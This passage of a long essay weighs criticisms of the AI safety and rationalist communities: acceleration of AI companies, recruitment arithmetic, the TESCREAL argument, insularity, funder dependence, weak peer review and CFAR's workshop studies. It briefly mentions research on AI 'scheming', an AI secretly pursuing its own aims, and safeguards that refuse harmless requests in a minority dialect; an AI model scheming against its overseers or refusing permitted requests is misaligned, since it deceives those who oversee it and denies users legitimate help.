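The order of events matters more to the objection than Coxon's motives. If the reports are right, he knew the argument that AI could destroy humanity years before he worked on a large language model, and still spent three years making such models more powerful. So knowing the argument doesn't reliably keep people out of capabilities research. But the reports can't show that the argument led him into it. Coxon had studied mathematics at Cambridge and won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI companies recruit many people with similar backgrounds who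 have had no contact with rationalists. One case also can't show how common this path is, especially since the reports came out only because Coxon resigned, and people who stay rarely get such coverage.

Even in Coxon's case, it is hard to tell whether his career has helped or hurt. His resignation post had more than 115 million views, and Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development. If the communities are to blame for Coxon's three years of pretraining work, they also deserve some credit for his warning.

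### Whether the companies would have come anyway

The most common reply is that somebody would have built these companies anyway. Computing was getting cheaper, and Google and others were already investing in machine learning. Habryka accepts part of this. One commenter on his messages took him to believe that the communities had brought advanced AI forward by more than ten years. He replied that he put the probability of that at about 3%, because somebody would have tried today's methods within a decade unless hardware stopped improving. Another commenter, who was "very angry" about what had happened, put the expected speed-up at around five years.

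Both numbers are guesses, and no one has a good way to improve them. Still, the reply is weaker than it sounds, because even if the companies were inevitable, they could have arrived several years early. Five more years would have been a long time for so small a field to prepare.

The grantmaker doubts that the extra years would have been worth much. Without the communities, the grantmaker argues, AI would have come somewhat later, but no movement would already have been thinking about catastrophic risk, and people would have faced it with less understanding. This is a good reply to anyone who wishes the communities had never existed. But it doesn't help much against critics who would have kept the warnings and research papers and object only to investing in Anthropic and giving $30 million to OpenAI.

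### Influence from inside

Defenders of jobs at AI companies also argue that a company will make better decisions if it employs people worried about AI risk. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, discussed this with Habryka in the comments on *Shutting down the Lightcone offices*. Habryka remembered Shah saying that nearly all DeepMind's safety work was meant to show that the problem was hard and convince colleagues that it was real. Shah thought Habryka had misunderstood him, and listed technical projects on supervising AI systems and understanding their inner workings. But he agreed that a good part of the team's work, and especially his own, was meant to make the problem credible to others, and he defended this as worthwhile.

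If Shah's approach succeeds, it can reach the people who decide what to build. Habryka worries that it also makes the company look responsible, which helps it hire and reassure regulators whether or not any decision changes. He described Anthropic's strategy as a promise that good people would do a lot of capabilities research, gain influence and then behave better than their rivals. He wrote that this could work, but that outsiders would have to trust Anthropic's leaders, whose character he could judge only slightly better than he had judged that of FTX's leaders.

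Outsiders rarely see which decisions safety staff have changed, so there is little evidence of how much influence they have. In the best-known attempt to use power inside a company, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 for not being consistently candid with it. Two of the board's members had ties to effective altruism. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. The directors had the legal authority to remove him, but the staff and investors wanted him to stay. Safety researchers usually have less authority than a board, though they may have more success influencing smaller decisions, such as whether to run another test before a release.

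### The break-even sum

Suppose that a programme has 100 recruits, of whom 75 go into safety and 25 into capabilities research. Call the value of one safety recruit's work 1, and let k be the amount of such work that each capabilities recruit undoes. The net effect is then

75 − 25k

This is zero when k is 3, so if a quarter of recruits do capabilities work, the programme does net harm only if each of them undoes more than three safety recruits' work. MATS reports eight safety recruits for every one in capabilities, which raises the break-even value of k to 8.

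As with the multiplier argument, the result changes if some people would have done the same thing without the programme. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Case, per 100 recruits | Safety researchers added | Capabilities researchers added | Break-even k |
|---|---|---|---|
| The programme caused every move | 75 | 25 | 3 |
| 50 of the safety recruits would have joined anyway | 25 | 25 | 1 |
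| 20 of the capabilities recruits would have done that work anyway | 75 | 5 | 15 |
| 15 of the safety recruits would otherwise have done capabilities research | 75 | 10 | 7.5 |

In the last row, the programme draws people away from capabilities research and into safety research. A behavioural scientist proposed making this the movement's main strategy, by talking to AI researchers individually. A critic replied that more than 10,000 people had attended a single machine-learning conference in 2019, and that several prominent researchers had spent dozens of hours on the arguments without changing their minds. The critic also warned that the campaign might give reckless people the idea of racing. A supporter answered that the campaign could focus on the fewer than 1,000 people who did most of the important work.

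The value of k also depends on the sizes of the two fields. In the 2026 discussion, one reader imagined 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. One more person would then enlarge the safety field by 0.1% or the capabilities field by 0.01%. If a 1% increase in capabilities research does as much harm as a 1% increase in safety research does good, k is 0.1, far below any value in the table. For k to be 3, the increase in capabilities research would have to do 30 times as much harm as the increase in safety research does good. The commenter from MATS thought that one typical new safety researcher probably made up for about 100 typical new capabilities researchers, which makes k about 0.01.

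These low values depend on counting everyone who works on capabilities. If only 1,000 people advance the most capable systems, a recruit who joins them enlarges that group by 0.1%, and k rises to 1. k is higher still if extra time is worth much more than extra research, as Habryka believes. Another reader objected that some safety work should count as a harm, because methods that keep today's systems under control may let companies build stronger ones that those methods can't control.

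An average also hides the rare recruit who has an enormous effect. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 recruits do safety work and ten do capabilities work. Nine of the ten each undo one safety recruit's work, but the tenth founds a company that undoes the work of 2,000 safety recruits. The programme has done net harm, although 99% of its recruits do safety work. Organisers would struggle to screen that person out, because someone with the drive to found a safety organisation could also found an AI company.

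## The objection that the field is insular and ideologically narrow

Habryka and others who blame the communities for strengthening AI companies mostly share the communities' fear of advanced AI. Many critics in universities and the press don't share it, or think it has crowded out everything else. They object that a small group of like-minded people, paid by a few donors, has decided what AI safety means. This objection combines several claims, some much better supported than others: that the group produces its own evidence, that its ideas descend from eugenics, that it neglects people whom AI already harms, and that outsiders rarely check its research.

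### A community that produces its own evidence

Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the politics of technology, and four colleagues began studying the field at Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP. Their paper, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), describes the field as an epistemic community, meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. To find out what keeps this community together, they analysed its web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

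Some critics illustrate this objection with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and follows the online forums. The student chooses a career to reduce the risk from AI, takes a job building language models, and reads safety papers on the same forums after work. At each step, the student learns what to believe and whom to trust from people who hold the same basic views.

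Ahmed and her colleagues argue that building the community and producing knowledge reinforce each other. A forecast that advanced AI will arrive soon gives a student a reason to change careers, and the student's later research may inform the next forecast. Prizes draw in outsiders, but usually to work on the community's own questions. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would greatly change its probabilities for various AI outcomes. The offer invited real disagreement, but on questions the fund's staff had chosen.

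The paper also describes how the Future Fund's money strengthened the community and spread its ideas. By the time the fund collapsed, members worked throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organisations, so their influence continued.

Ahmed and her colleagues give a good account of how a mistaken belief could spread through the field. They chose not to study any parallel community in depth, so their account cannot show that the field makes more mistakes than others do. Economists also have their own journals, jargon and prizes, and train the students who later review their work. But people who forecast extinction have more reason to worry about hearing only from each other, because they cannot check their forecasts the way economists can eventually check a forecast of inflation.

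### The TESCREAL argument

The paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*. The issue's editors argued that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what researchers can say in mainstream computer science publications, according to *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024). The issue also included a much harsher paper by Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist.

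Longtermism is the view that the effects of people's actions on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics. It supplies the last letter of TESCREAL, Gebru and Torres's name for seven overlapping ideologies. The others are transhumanism (using technology to enhance human beings), extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism and effective altruism. As Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the paper, the argument has roughly these steps:

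1. Twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism.
2. The other ideologies grew out of transhumanism, and share many of its members and its hopes for utopia and fears of apocalypse.
3. People who hold these ideologies still show the prejudices of the eugenicists, including a preoccupation with IQ.
4. These ideologies, and the billionaires who subscribe to them, drive the race to build artificial general intelligence.
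5. A system meant to do everything has no defined purpose, so nobody can design proper tests for it. The race therefore produces unsafe systems, and talk of existential risk helps companies avoid responsibility for the harm.

Much of the history is right. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Globaia's guide to the paper dates the word to 1957. Yudkowsky began on an extropian mailing list, and several donors on Jaiswal's list also appear in the history of the AI companies.

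But an idea's origin does not show that it is false. Francis Galton founded eugenics and also introduced the statistical idea of correlation, which researchers of every political view now use. Similarly, the first two steps have no bearing on whether people could lose control of an AI system. The argument for the danger also does not depend on IQ. A system that could plan, persuade and write software better than any person might be dangerous even if no single number can measure human intelligence.

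An idea's history does matter when it explains why people believe it. If most people in the field had picked up their fear of AI from friends, the fact that thousands share it would be weak evidence that it is justified. Old prejudices would also matter if they still influenced whom the field recruits or which harms it notices. The third step is therefore important, but it needs evidence about people today. Gebru and Torres quote offensive statements by prominent figures and point to support for Charles Murray, a writer known for his claims about race and IQ. These examples count against those people, but cannot show how common such attitudes are among people now working on AI safety.

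Ozy Brennan replied to Torres in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in Asterisk, a magazine with close ties to effective altruism. Brennan accepts that the label draws attention to assumptions that many people in Silicon Valley share without noticing. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay would cost lives, but both expect AI to transform the future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections, though it would still be a mistake to treat them as one party. Torres thinks the similarity goes deeper, and has written that the visions of the future held by the two sides of the AI debate are "more or less identical", in an article quoted on DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*.

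Brennan and Torres also disagree about whether longtermists would sacrifice living people for trillions who might one day exist. Brennan argues that the real dispute is factual, since people who think AI might kill everyone within 30 years will worry about it whether or not they care about the distant future, while people who don't think so will worry more about climate change. This is a good defence of people who think the danger is large and near, but a weaker one of anyone who would accept serious harm now for a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction. Brennan says most effective altruists refuse to follow longtermist reasoning that far, but admits they find it hard to justify where they stop.

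The fifth step doesn't depend on the other four. A drug company can test whether a pill treats a particular illness, but nobody can test a general-purpose system in every situation where people might use it. Many people in AI safety agree, and MIRI's campaign for a halt rests partly on a similar worry. Gebru and Torres, who want developers to build systems with a limited, well-defined purpose, are closer to MIRI on this point than either side is to the AI companies.

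### Doubts that stay within the framework

Critics can also argue that the communities' ideas are too narrow without discussing their ancestry. Venkatesh Rao, a blogger who has known many rationalists for almost 20 years, thinks they are good at expressing uncertainty inside a model and bad at doubting the model itself. *EA Safety* (Rao 2026) gives the example of someone who readily lowers a probability from 80% to 60% but never asks whether another discipline or moral tradition might reveal something that the calculation leaves out. Calibration training does not correct this fault, because a forecaster can have a perfect Brier score on a list of questions and still have left out the most important one.

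Eric Drexler, a researcher who has written about advanced technology since the 1980s, made a more specific complaint in an EA Forum discussion of mistakes in field-building. He wrote that the field assumes, almost as dogma, that any sufficiently capable AI will resemble an animal, with a single point of view and a drive to survive. Animals have these traits because they evolved by competing to reproduce, and AI systems did not. If he is right, researchers may have spent years on the dangers of one kind of system while neglecting safer ways to organise AI.

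Drexler's complaint also shows that people inside the field criticise its basic assumptions. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024, about how human-level AI might develop, what could go wrong, and how well the community had done. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is an AI system with the wrong aims taking control. But the interviewer met more opposition to such views than expected, and concluded that the experts were more divided than an outsider might think. The sample is too small to show how common each view is, but it does show that people in the field disagree.

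### Whose safety

Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office, published *AI safety on whose terms?* in *Science* in 2023. They pointed out that AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. Britain had just put £100 million into a new taskforce and was planning a summit. Lazar and Nelson thought the technical research then guiding priorities could not answer some of the most important questions.

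Suppose a welfare office uses an AI system to look for fraud, and the system wrongly accuses hundreds of people. The system may be doing exactly what the office asked. Research on keeping AI under its operator's control would not help these people, because their problem is with the operator. They need a right of appeal and some say in whether the office uses the system at all.

The usual reply is that extinction is worse than any of this. In *Whose Safety?*, written with Serena Oduro, Silva (2026) quotes Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute as saying that other issues will cease to matter once everyone is extinct. That is a strong reason to work on preventing extinction if the chance of it is more than tiny, but a weaker reason to leave discrimination out of AI safety, since different people can work on the two problems and some methods help with both.

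Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5% of the papers to 6.4%, overtaking research on AI ethics. Of the 2,182 safety papers, only eight mentioned race, and none named Black communities. About 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers.

The result about race is less surprising given how Silva and Oduro classified papers. They put each paper into a single category, and their definition of AI ethics included research on discrimination. Their definition of AI safety covered misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. A paper mainly about racial bias would therefore normally count as ethics, even if it also made AI safer. They also used only titles and abstracts, so they would have missed any discussion of race later in a paper.

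Their survey of company policies avoids this problem. The leading AI companies publish frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities in a model would require extra safeguards. Most cover biological and other weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not racial discrimination, though NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions. How the field defines safety can thus determine which harms a company has promised to act on.

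Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, consider removing the boundary by defining AI safety simply as research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They point out that this conflicts with how many researchers and organisations in the field talk about it. A wider definition would let people who study discrimination call their work AI safety, and perhaps give them a claim to the field's money. Funders would still have to decide how to divide that money between current harms and a possible future catastrophe.

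### How separate the two camps are

Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety often talk as though they belong to rival camps. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure how separate the two groups are. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They classed an author as pure safety if all the matching keywords in that author's papers came from the safety list, pure ethics if they all came from the ethics list, and mixed otherwise.

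They then examined who wrote papers with whom, counting only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, and found that 83.1% of the co-authorship links joined people in the same category. If the pure safety and pure ethics authors had chosen partners from the two groups at random, about 51% of the links would have stayed within a group. People prefer to work with others in their own field, as they probably do in most of science.

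Other results in the study make the gap look smaller. About 51% of the 4,564 authors were mixed, meaning they had used the vocabulary of both fields. Roytburg and Miller also measured how many steps separate two authors, where each step joins two people who have written a paper together. The table gives the percentage of pairs connected within a given number of steps.

| Maximum steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
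|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Within five steps, an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be connected to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. The cross-field rate is still below the 21.5% that Roytburg and Miller would expect from randomly shuffled labels. By seven steps, the difference between that rate and the average within the two fields is no longer statistically significant.

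They also warn that the two fields depend on a few people to connect them. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels. Most of this dependence arises because a few researchers have a great many co-authors, and it would exist even without the quarrels between the two fields.

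The study provides little information about rationalists and effective altruists in particular. Its safety keywords include "jailbreaking" and "interpretability", terms used by thousands of researchers with no connection to either community. An isolated community would be most likely to publish on LessWrong or in papers that have not been through a conference, and the study leaves out both.

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) presents evidence that AI safety as a whole is broader than its critics and some of its leaders suggest. The researchers searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research in November 2023, added papers related to 11 influential ones, and selected 383 for review. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as classifiers that fail when images are corrupted or labels are wrong. Others studied attacks on AI systems, or how to let a system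 learn by trial and error without doing damage. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that this work continues the tradition of safety engineering in fields such as aviation. They fear that equating AI safety with existential risk drives away people who could help, and makes those who doubt the risk resist safety measures in general.

The review's search terms account for some of this variety. The search covered papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and statisticians had used "robust" for methods that tolerate bad data long before AI safety was a field. It also left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. The review is therefore evidence against the claim that all safety research is about extinction, but it doesn't show whether the part that grew out of the two communities is narrow. Some critics would even take it as support for their objection, since it suggests that a small group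 has attached its own concerns to the name of a much larger field.

### Dependence on a few funders

*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a 2025 essay by Celia Ford in Transformer, describes how that part of the field works. The essay's publisher gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, the network's largest donor, so even this criticism of the network depends on that donor's funding.

Ford reports that American government agencies have little interest in alignment research, so nonprofits turn to donors who already worry about advanced AI. Funders can influence research without punishing critics, because researchers who need a salary will propose work they expect the funder to like, and those who think the whole approach is wrong may not apply.

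The connections are also personal. The evaluator METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI. Christiano went on to head safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. METR has hired people who used to work for Coefficient Giving, Longview and 80,000 Hours. Ford's sources said people generally handled such conflicts of interest in good faith, but outsiders can't easily confirm this.

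Mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, may show how insularity affects research. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for it misguided and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Academics who study language models complained that newcomers ignored their conferences and kept rediscovering their methods. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe dryly explained why some academics joined in anyway, writing, "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." But the subject also attracts people because it is interesting, and the enthusiasm did not rule out criticism, since Google DeepMind later pulled back from some of this work.

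Ahmed argues that work on everyday harms receives far less money than work on advanced AI. This may be changing. *Closing the Gap*, a personal blog by bradleclerc, reports that ten foundations announced in October 2025 that they would spend $500 million over five years on AI's effects on areas like democracy, education and work. That is about $100 million a year, less than a third of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025, but no single donor controls the money.

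### Criticism in politics and the press

The communities' influence in government became a political issue as their ideas reached lawmakers. In 2024 a bipartisan group of US senators published an AI policy plan that was mainly about innovation but included a section on safeguarding against risks. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, took that section as a sign that the safety community was politically relevant.

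Much of the hostility concerns policy staff. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy funded, places people with technical knowledge in congressional offices and government agencies. Critics suspect that these fellows direct lawmakers' attention towards the risk of human extinction and rules that large AI companies can afford but small ones cannot. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to bring about regulation that would favour it.

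Moskovitz's early investment in Anthropic gives some support to the suspicion, because he also paid for policy work and stood to gain from the company's success. But Congress is short of technical staff, and companies and scientific societies have also paid for fellowships there. The source of an adviser's salary is a good reason to demand disclosure and a second opinion, but it doesn't show that the advice is wrong. PauseAI and MIRI also want restrictions that would stop Anthropic's main work, so they are probably not trying to enrich its investors.

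The press took more interest in the network after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Josh Marshall, the founder of Talking Points Memo, wrote that the popular versions of effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism were a mixture of absurd and nonsensical ideas, and that it gave him pause that so many of the people predicting disaster were followers of them. But he added that this would not mean AI was safe. The same caution applies to much of the coverage, which often focuses more on who is worried than on whether they are right.

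Ahmed thinks the press has mostly been too friendly to the AI safety field. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she says that philanthropic money funds journalism fellows in major newsrooms, and that some of them arrive with the field's assumptions. She also estimates that about a fifth of the people on *Time*'s recent lists of the most influential people in AI come from AI safety, which could lead readers to mistake a minority view for the consensus. But a list of influential people should include a minority that has changed government policy, even if its views are not the consensus.

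Insularity can also harm the field politically. In April 2026, after a violent attack that PauseAI and other safety groups condemned, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggested that such an attack may have been foreseeable, because a technical community had raised the alarm about extinction before building a broad coalition that could turn people's fear and anger into ordinary politics. One attack is little evidence for a general theory, but organisers have good reasons to want such a coalition anyway.

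### Weak outside review

Many researchers in the field publish first, or only, on LessWrong or in papers that no journal has reviewed. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not use the usual conferences. They tended to say that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write such papers, and were too busy. The first reason suggests that they did not expect to learn much from people they did not already work with.

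Speed still matters. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Ford that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the leading edge of AI is like three years elsewhere. Peer review in computer science is also often poor, because reviewers are overworked and unpaid, and some have ChatGPT do the reviewing. Researchers across machine learning now release papers before review, so AI safety is less unusual in this than critics sometimes imply.

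People who expect to find something may see it where it isn't. A team of researchers quoted in Ford's essay compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Some of the scientists read too much into the apes' gestures because they wanted the apes to talk. Most papers on scheming similarly come from a small set of overlapping authors who already expected AI to become dangerous. The team wants stricter experiments because it takes the risk seriously.

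AI companies have a different bias. A former OpenAI researcher told Ford that staff needed far less evidence to publish a claim about how good AI would be than to discuss its disadvantages. Reviewers who belong to neither the companies nor the communities could help with both problems.

Defenders reply that academics excluded the field first. Krueger says that until recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe", and Saphra compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Researchers who could not get a fair hearing in universities had to build their own forums and find their own donors. This explains well how the isolation began, but it is a weaker reason to continue it now that, in Saphra's words, safety is a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments.

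Some readers who commented on the essay at Transformer thought the isolation was already ending. They pointed out that BlueDot Impact advertises on LinkedIn, that most MATS scholars publish at a major conference, and that Britain's AI Security Institute had offered £15 million in research grants and found twice as many projects worth funding as it could afford. Another reader, who runs an AI safety programme, agreed with Ford that the community works like a start-up and spends too little time checking its assumptions.

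### Proposals for stricter norms

Keivan Navaie, a professor at Lancaster University, thinks safety research needs stricter standards than other AI research. Most AI researchers want to show that a system can do something, and are happy if it succeeds 99.9% of the time. A safety researcher may need to show that a system will never do something, because the other 0.1% could include a catastrophe. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) proposes a code of eight principles and a three-level scale for scoring papers against them. Researchers would have to report worst cases and seek independent verification. They could choose a more limited level of disclosure if full disclosure could help someone misuse AI or would reveal company secrets.

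In a pilot study, Navaie read ten alignment papers and found that nine discussed the remaining risks or uncertainties. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. With so small a sample, the true share of papers that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. The measure is also harsh, since other researchers can rarely replicate a result before it is published, and Navaie did not count later checks. He did not score papers from other areas of AI, so the pilot cannot show that safety research is worse. He is now extending it to at least 30 papers, with a second person scoring them independently.

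Roytburg and Miller would focus on bringing safety and ethics researchers together. They suggest conference sessions that require technical researchers and social scientists to write papers together, with reviewers from both fields. They also propose shared tests that check whether a model both resists attempts to make it misbehave and treats different groups of people fairly. Such a test would reveal a safeguard that blocks dangerous requests but also refuses harmless ones in a minority dialect. Without a shared test, safety researchers might call that safeguard a success while ethics researchers notice only its bias.

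Researchers who adopt Navaie's code on their own will publish later than their rivals, so he expects that conferences, funders or companies would have to encourage everyone to adopt it together. The field's dependence on a few donors could help here. If Coefficient Giving paid for independent checks and made them a condition of its grants, many nonprofits would soon comply. But this would also give Coefficient Giving even more influence over what counts as good research, unless it let people outside the network choose the checkers.

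## Does rationality training improve judgement?

Critics who find AI safety insular mostly want outsiders to check its research. The rationalists' training also needs checking, because much of the case for better reasoning depends on it. Yudkowsky warned in 2009 that a school of rationality without tests would gain prestige from the number of its students. About 1,900 people have attended one of CFAR's longer programmes, according to *What’s going on at CFAR?* (Salamon, 2025). CFAR also tried several times to find out what the workshops did for them.

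### A trial with 32 people

In summer 2012 CFAR randomly admitted 15 of 32 applicants and used the other 17 as a control group. Random admission matters because people who sign up for a rationality workshop may already be about to change their lives.

A year later, CFAR found no upward trend in income, happiness or exercise. The study had so few participants that it could have detected only a very large effect on something like income. Staff said they had expected most results to be negative, and had asked many questions to learn which ones deserved a larger test.

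The trial found gains on brief measures of emotional stability and self-efficacy, a person's confidence that they can solve the problems they face. But Dan Keys warns in *2015 Longitudinal Study* that a small sample and a long list of questions make false positives more likely.

CFAR had also interviewed applicants about intellectual topics and scored how well they reasoned. This was probably the closest it came to measuring what the workshops were for. However, the scores were unreliable and took a lot of work to produce, so CFAR did not repeat the interviews a year later.

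### The 2015 study

CFAR's next study was larger but had no control group. CFAR surveyed 196 people about a week before they attended a four-day workshop between February 2014 and April 2015, and 135 of them answered again about a year later. Their average age was about 27. Keys explains that a randomised control group would have meant finding people who wanted to attend and keeping them away for a year. A LessWrong reader suggested instead comparing attendees with people who had wanted to come but couldn't make the dates. Keys doubted that CFAR could find enough of them.

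Keys reports the changes as d, the average change divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores differed before the workshop. Suppose participants initially rated their satisfaction with work at 4.5 out of 7 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5. A d of 0.36 would be a rise of about half a point, enough to move an average participant from the 50th percentile of the group's original scores to about the 64th.

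| Measure | d | New percentile of an average participant | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | 67th | Yes |
| Emotions help rather than hinder | 0.41 | 66th | Yes |
| Satisfaction with work or study | 0.36 | 64th | Yes |
| How often people find useful techniques | 0.34 | 63rd | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | 59th | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | 58th | Yes |
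| Openness to ideas | 0.06 | 52nd | No |
| Income | 0.05 | 52nd | No |
| Hours worked | −0.10 | 46th | No |

Thirteen of the 24 main measures improved significantly, far more than chance would produce. Participants said they now found a useful new technique every 59 days, compared with every 98 days before. They tried more of the techniques they heard about and said a higher share worked, though they weren't hearing about more techniques than before.

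Nearly all of this evidence is self-reported. The two largest gains were on questions CFAR had written, and Keys trusts those results less because the workshop may have taught participants which answers sounded good. CFAR was also surveying two friends of each participant, a better check, but had not finished collecting their answers when Keys wrote.

People who gained little may also have ignored the second survey. If the 61 who didn't answer had not changed, the true effects would be 69% as large as those measured, and the gain in work satisfaction would fall from 0.36 to 0.25. Keys considers this too pessimistic. Staff pressed people from the last two workshops until 88% had replied, and their average gain was the same as in the whole sample.

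The lack of a control group is harder to make up for. Ordinary ageing can't explain the results, since conscientiousness typically rises by only about 0.03 a year in people's twenties. But some people may book a workshop because they feel stuck, and would have recovered without it. Keys asked colleagues whether participants usually arrived at a high or low point in their lives. The five who answered leaned very slightly towards a high point, but all stressed that they were guessing.

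Such changes are hard to interpret. For example, participants became more satisfied with their romantic lives, apparently because the share with a partner rose from 58% to 67%. The workshops may have made people bolder or introduced them to each other, but many single people in their twenties find a partner within a year anyway.

### The tests of bias

Someone can become happier and better organised while keeping the same mistaken beliefs about AI. Keys says the study did not focus on how well people form beliefs. But the survey included four tests of bias or faulty reasoning, and CFAR found no significant change on any of them.

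One test was a puzzle in which Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, who is not, and if she is unmarried, Jack is looking at her. Many people answer that they can't tell, because they don't know whether Anne is married.

Before the workshop, 34% of participants got this right, and a year later 43% did. The p-value was 0.31, meaning a gap at least this large would appear about 31% of the time if the workshop had no effect.

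The result is weak partly because a sensible precaution left CFAR comparing two groups of only about 60 people. People who have seen a puzzle once may do better the second time, so CFAR gave it to half of the participants before the workshop and to the other half afterwards. *Debiasing Architectural Decision-Making* (2025), an experiment on software design, criticises an earlier study for giving people a task both before and after training, because they may have learned from the first task instead of the training. By a rough calculation, CFAR's results are compatible with anything from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 26. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real nine-point rise, CFAR would have needed about 450 people in each group.

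The other tests covered calibration, anchoring (shifting an estimate towards a number one has just seen) and framing (answering differently when the same question is put differently). CFAR found no significant bias on these tests even before the workshop, so they couldn't show a reduction after it. The participants may already have been unusually good at such questions. Only 14% of people in an earlier study by psychologists had solved the puzzle, for instance. Or the tests may have been too weak to detect the participants' biases. The study therefore provides no evidence that CFAR improved people's judgement, and only very weak evidence that it didn't.

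### How CFAR chose what to teach

CFAR could not use these surveys to choose its classes. Keys explained why in the comments on *No standard metric for CFAR workshops?*, a post by a LessWrong user. The results arrived months late, it took several workshops to tell a change from random variation, and the survey couldn't show whether a particular class had improved.

In 2016 CFAR tried another measure. Staff read survey answers from former participants and counted those who had moved to a much better, high-impact path, if CFAR had played a significant part in the move. They counted 18% of those surveyed. But staff decided which paths were high-impact. A participant who thought carefully about AI, concluded that the danger was exaggerated and went back to accounting would probably not have counted, however good the reasoning.

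*Comment reply* (Salamon, 2022) argues that this sort of incentive helps explain why CFAR made less progress than Salamon had hoped. Classes survived if they convinced the instructors, students liked them, and students seemed to change in ways the instructors approved of. Whether a class helped anyone solve a difficult problem outside the workshop counted for much less.

Salamon had expected concern about AI to keep CFAR honest, because people who think their lives depend on good reasoning have a strong incentive to find out what works. But it could take years to learn whether a technique had improved AI safety research, while staff could see almost at once whether it made people consider a career in the field, admire CFAR or seem likely to defer to MIRI. Salamon now believes that these early signs shaped much of what she taught, although she told herself that she was helping people think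 rather than persuading them. In programmes that supported MIRI's research, however, staff could sometimes see a technique help with a concrete problem.

Her main example is "internal double crux", which applies double crux to a disagreement within one person. She based it on how mathematicians read a textbook. They may accept that a proof is valid but still not see why the theorem has to be true, so they go back and forth until they do. In CFAR's version, people spent about 90 minutes talking to themselves about whether the risk from AI was real, trying to reconcile their abstract beliefs with their gut expectations.

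The exercise got a prominent place in workshops largely because it often persuaded people to take AI risk seriously. Salamon now suspects that it often let the more articulate side of a person overrule the other, even when the articulate side was wrong. She once used it with a man she calls Bob, who had burned out badly while working on AI safety. After the session he happily reported that he no longer worried much about burnout. He went back to the work and burned out again about a year later.

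Bob might have burned out without the exercise, and Salamon says her whole account is guesswork. She has several similar stories, but no count of the people it helped. One reader replied that the class had taught them to listen to their gut feelings, and asked whether Bob was typical.

The same pressures affected AI Risk for Computer Scientists, a series of workshops that CFAR ran between 2018 and 2020, partly to help MIRI hire. MIRI kept much of its research private, so participants couldn't judge it by its results, and Salamon wanted them to see how well its people thought. She therefore avoided asking ignorant questions about neural networks, and often kept quiet about her own views when they conflicted with MIRI's and she thought they were probably wrong. She also chose classes partly to make the staff look capable.

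Salamon calls this minor and fairly normal deceptiveness. But it was a poor way to teach reasoning, because people learn a lot from watching an expert work through confusion. It also seems to break her 2016 rule against methods that would work less well if students understood them. The lawyer who objected to CFAR's new focus in 2016 had warned that its methods might come to serve its cause.

### What colleagues and alumni replied

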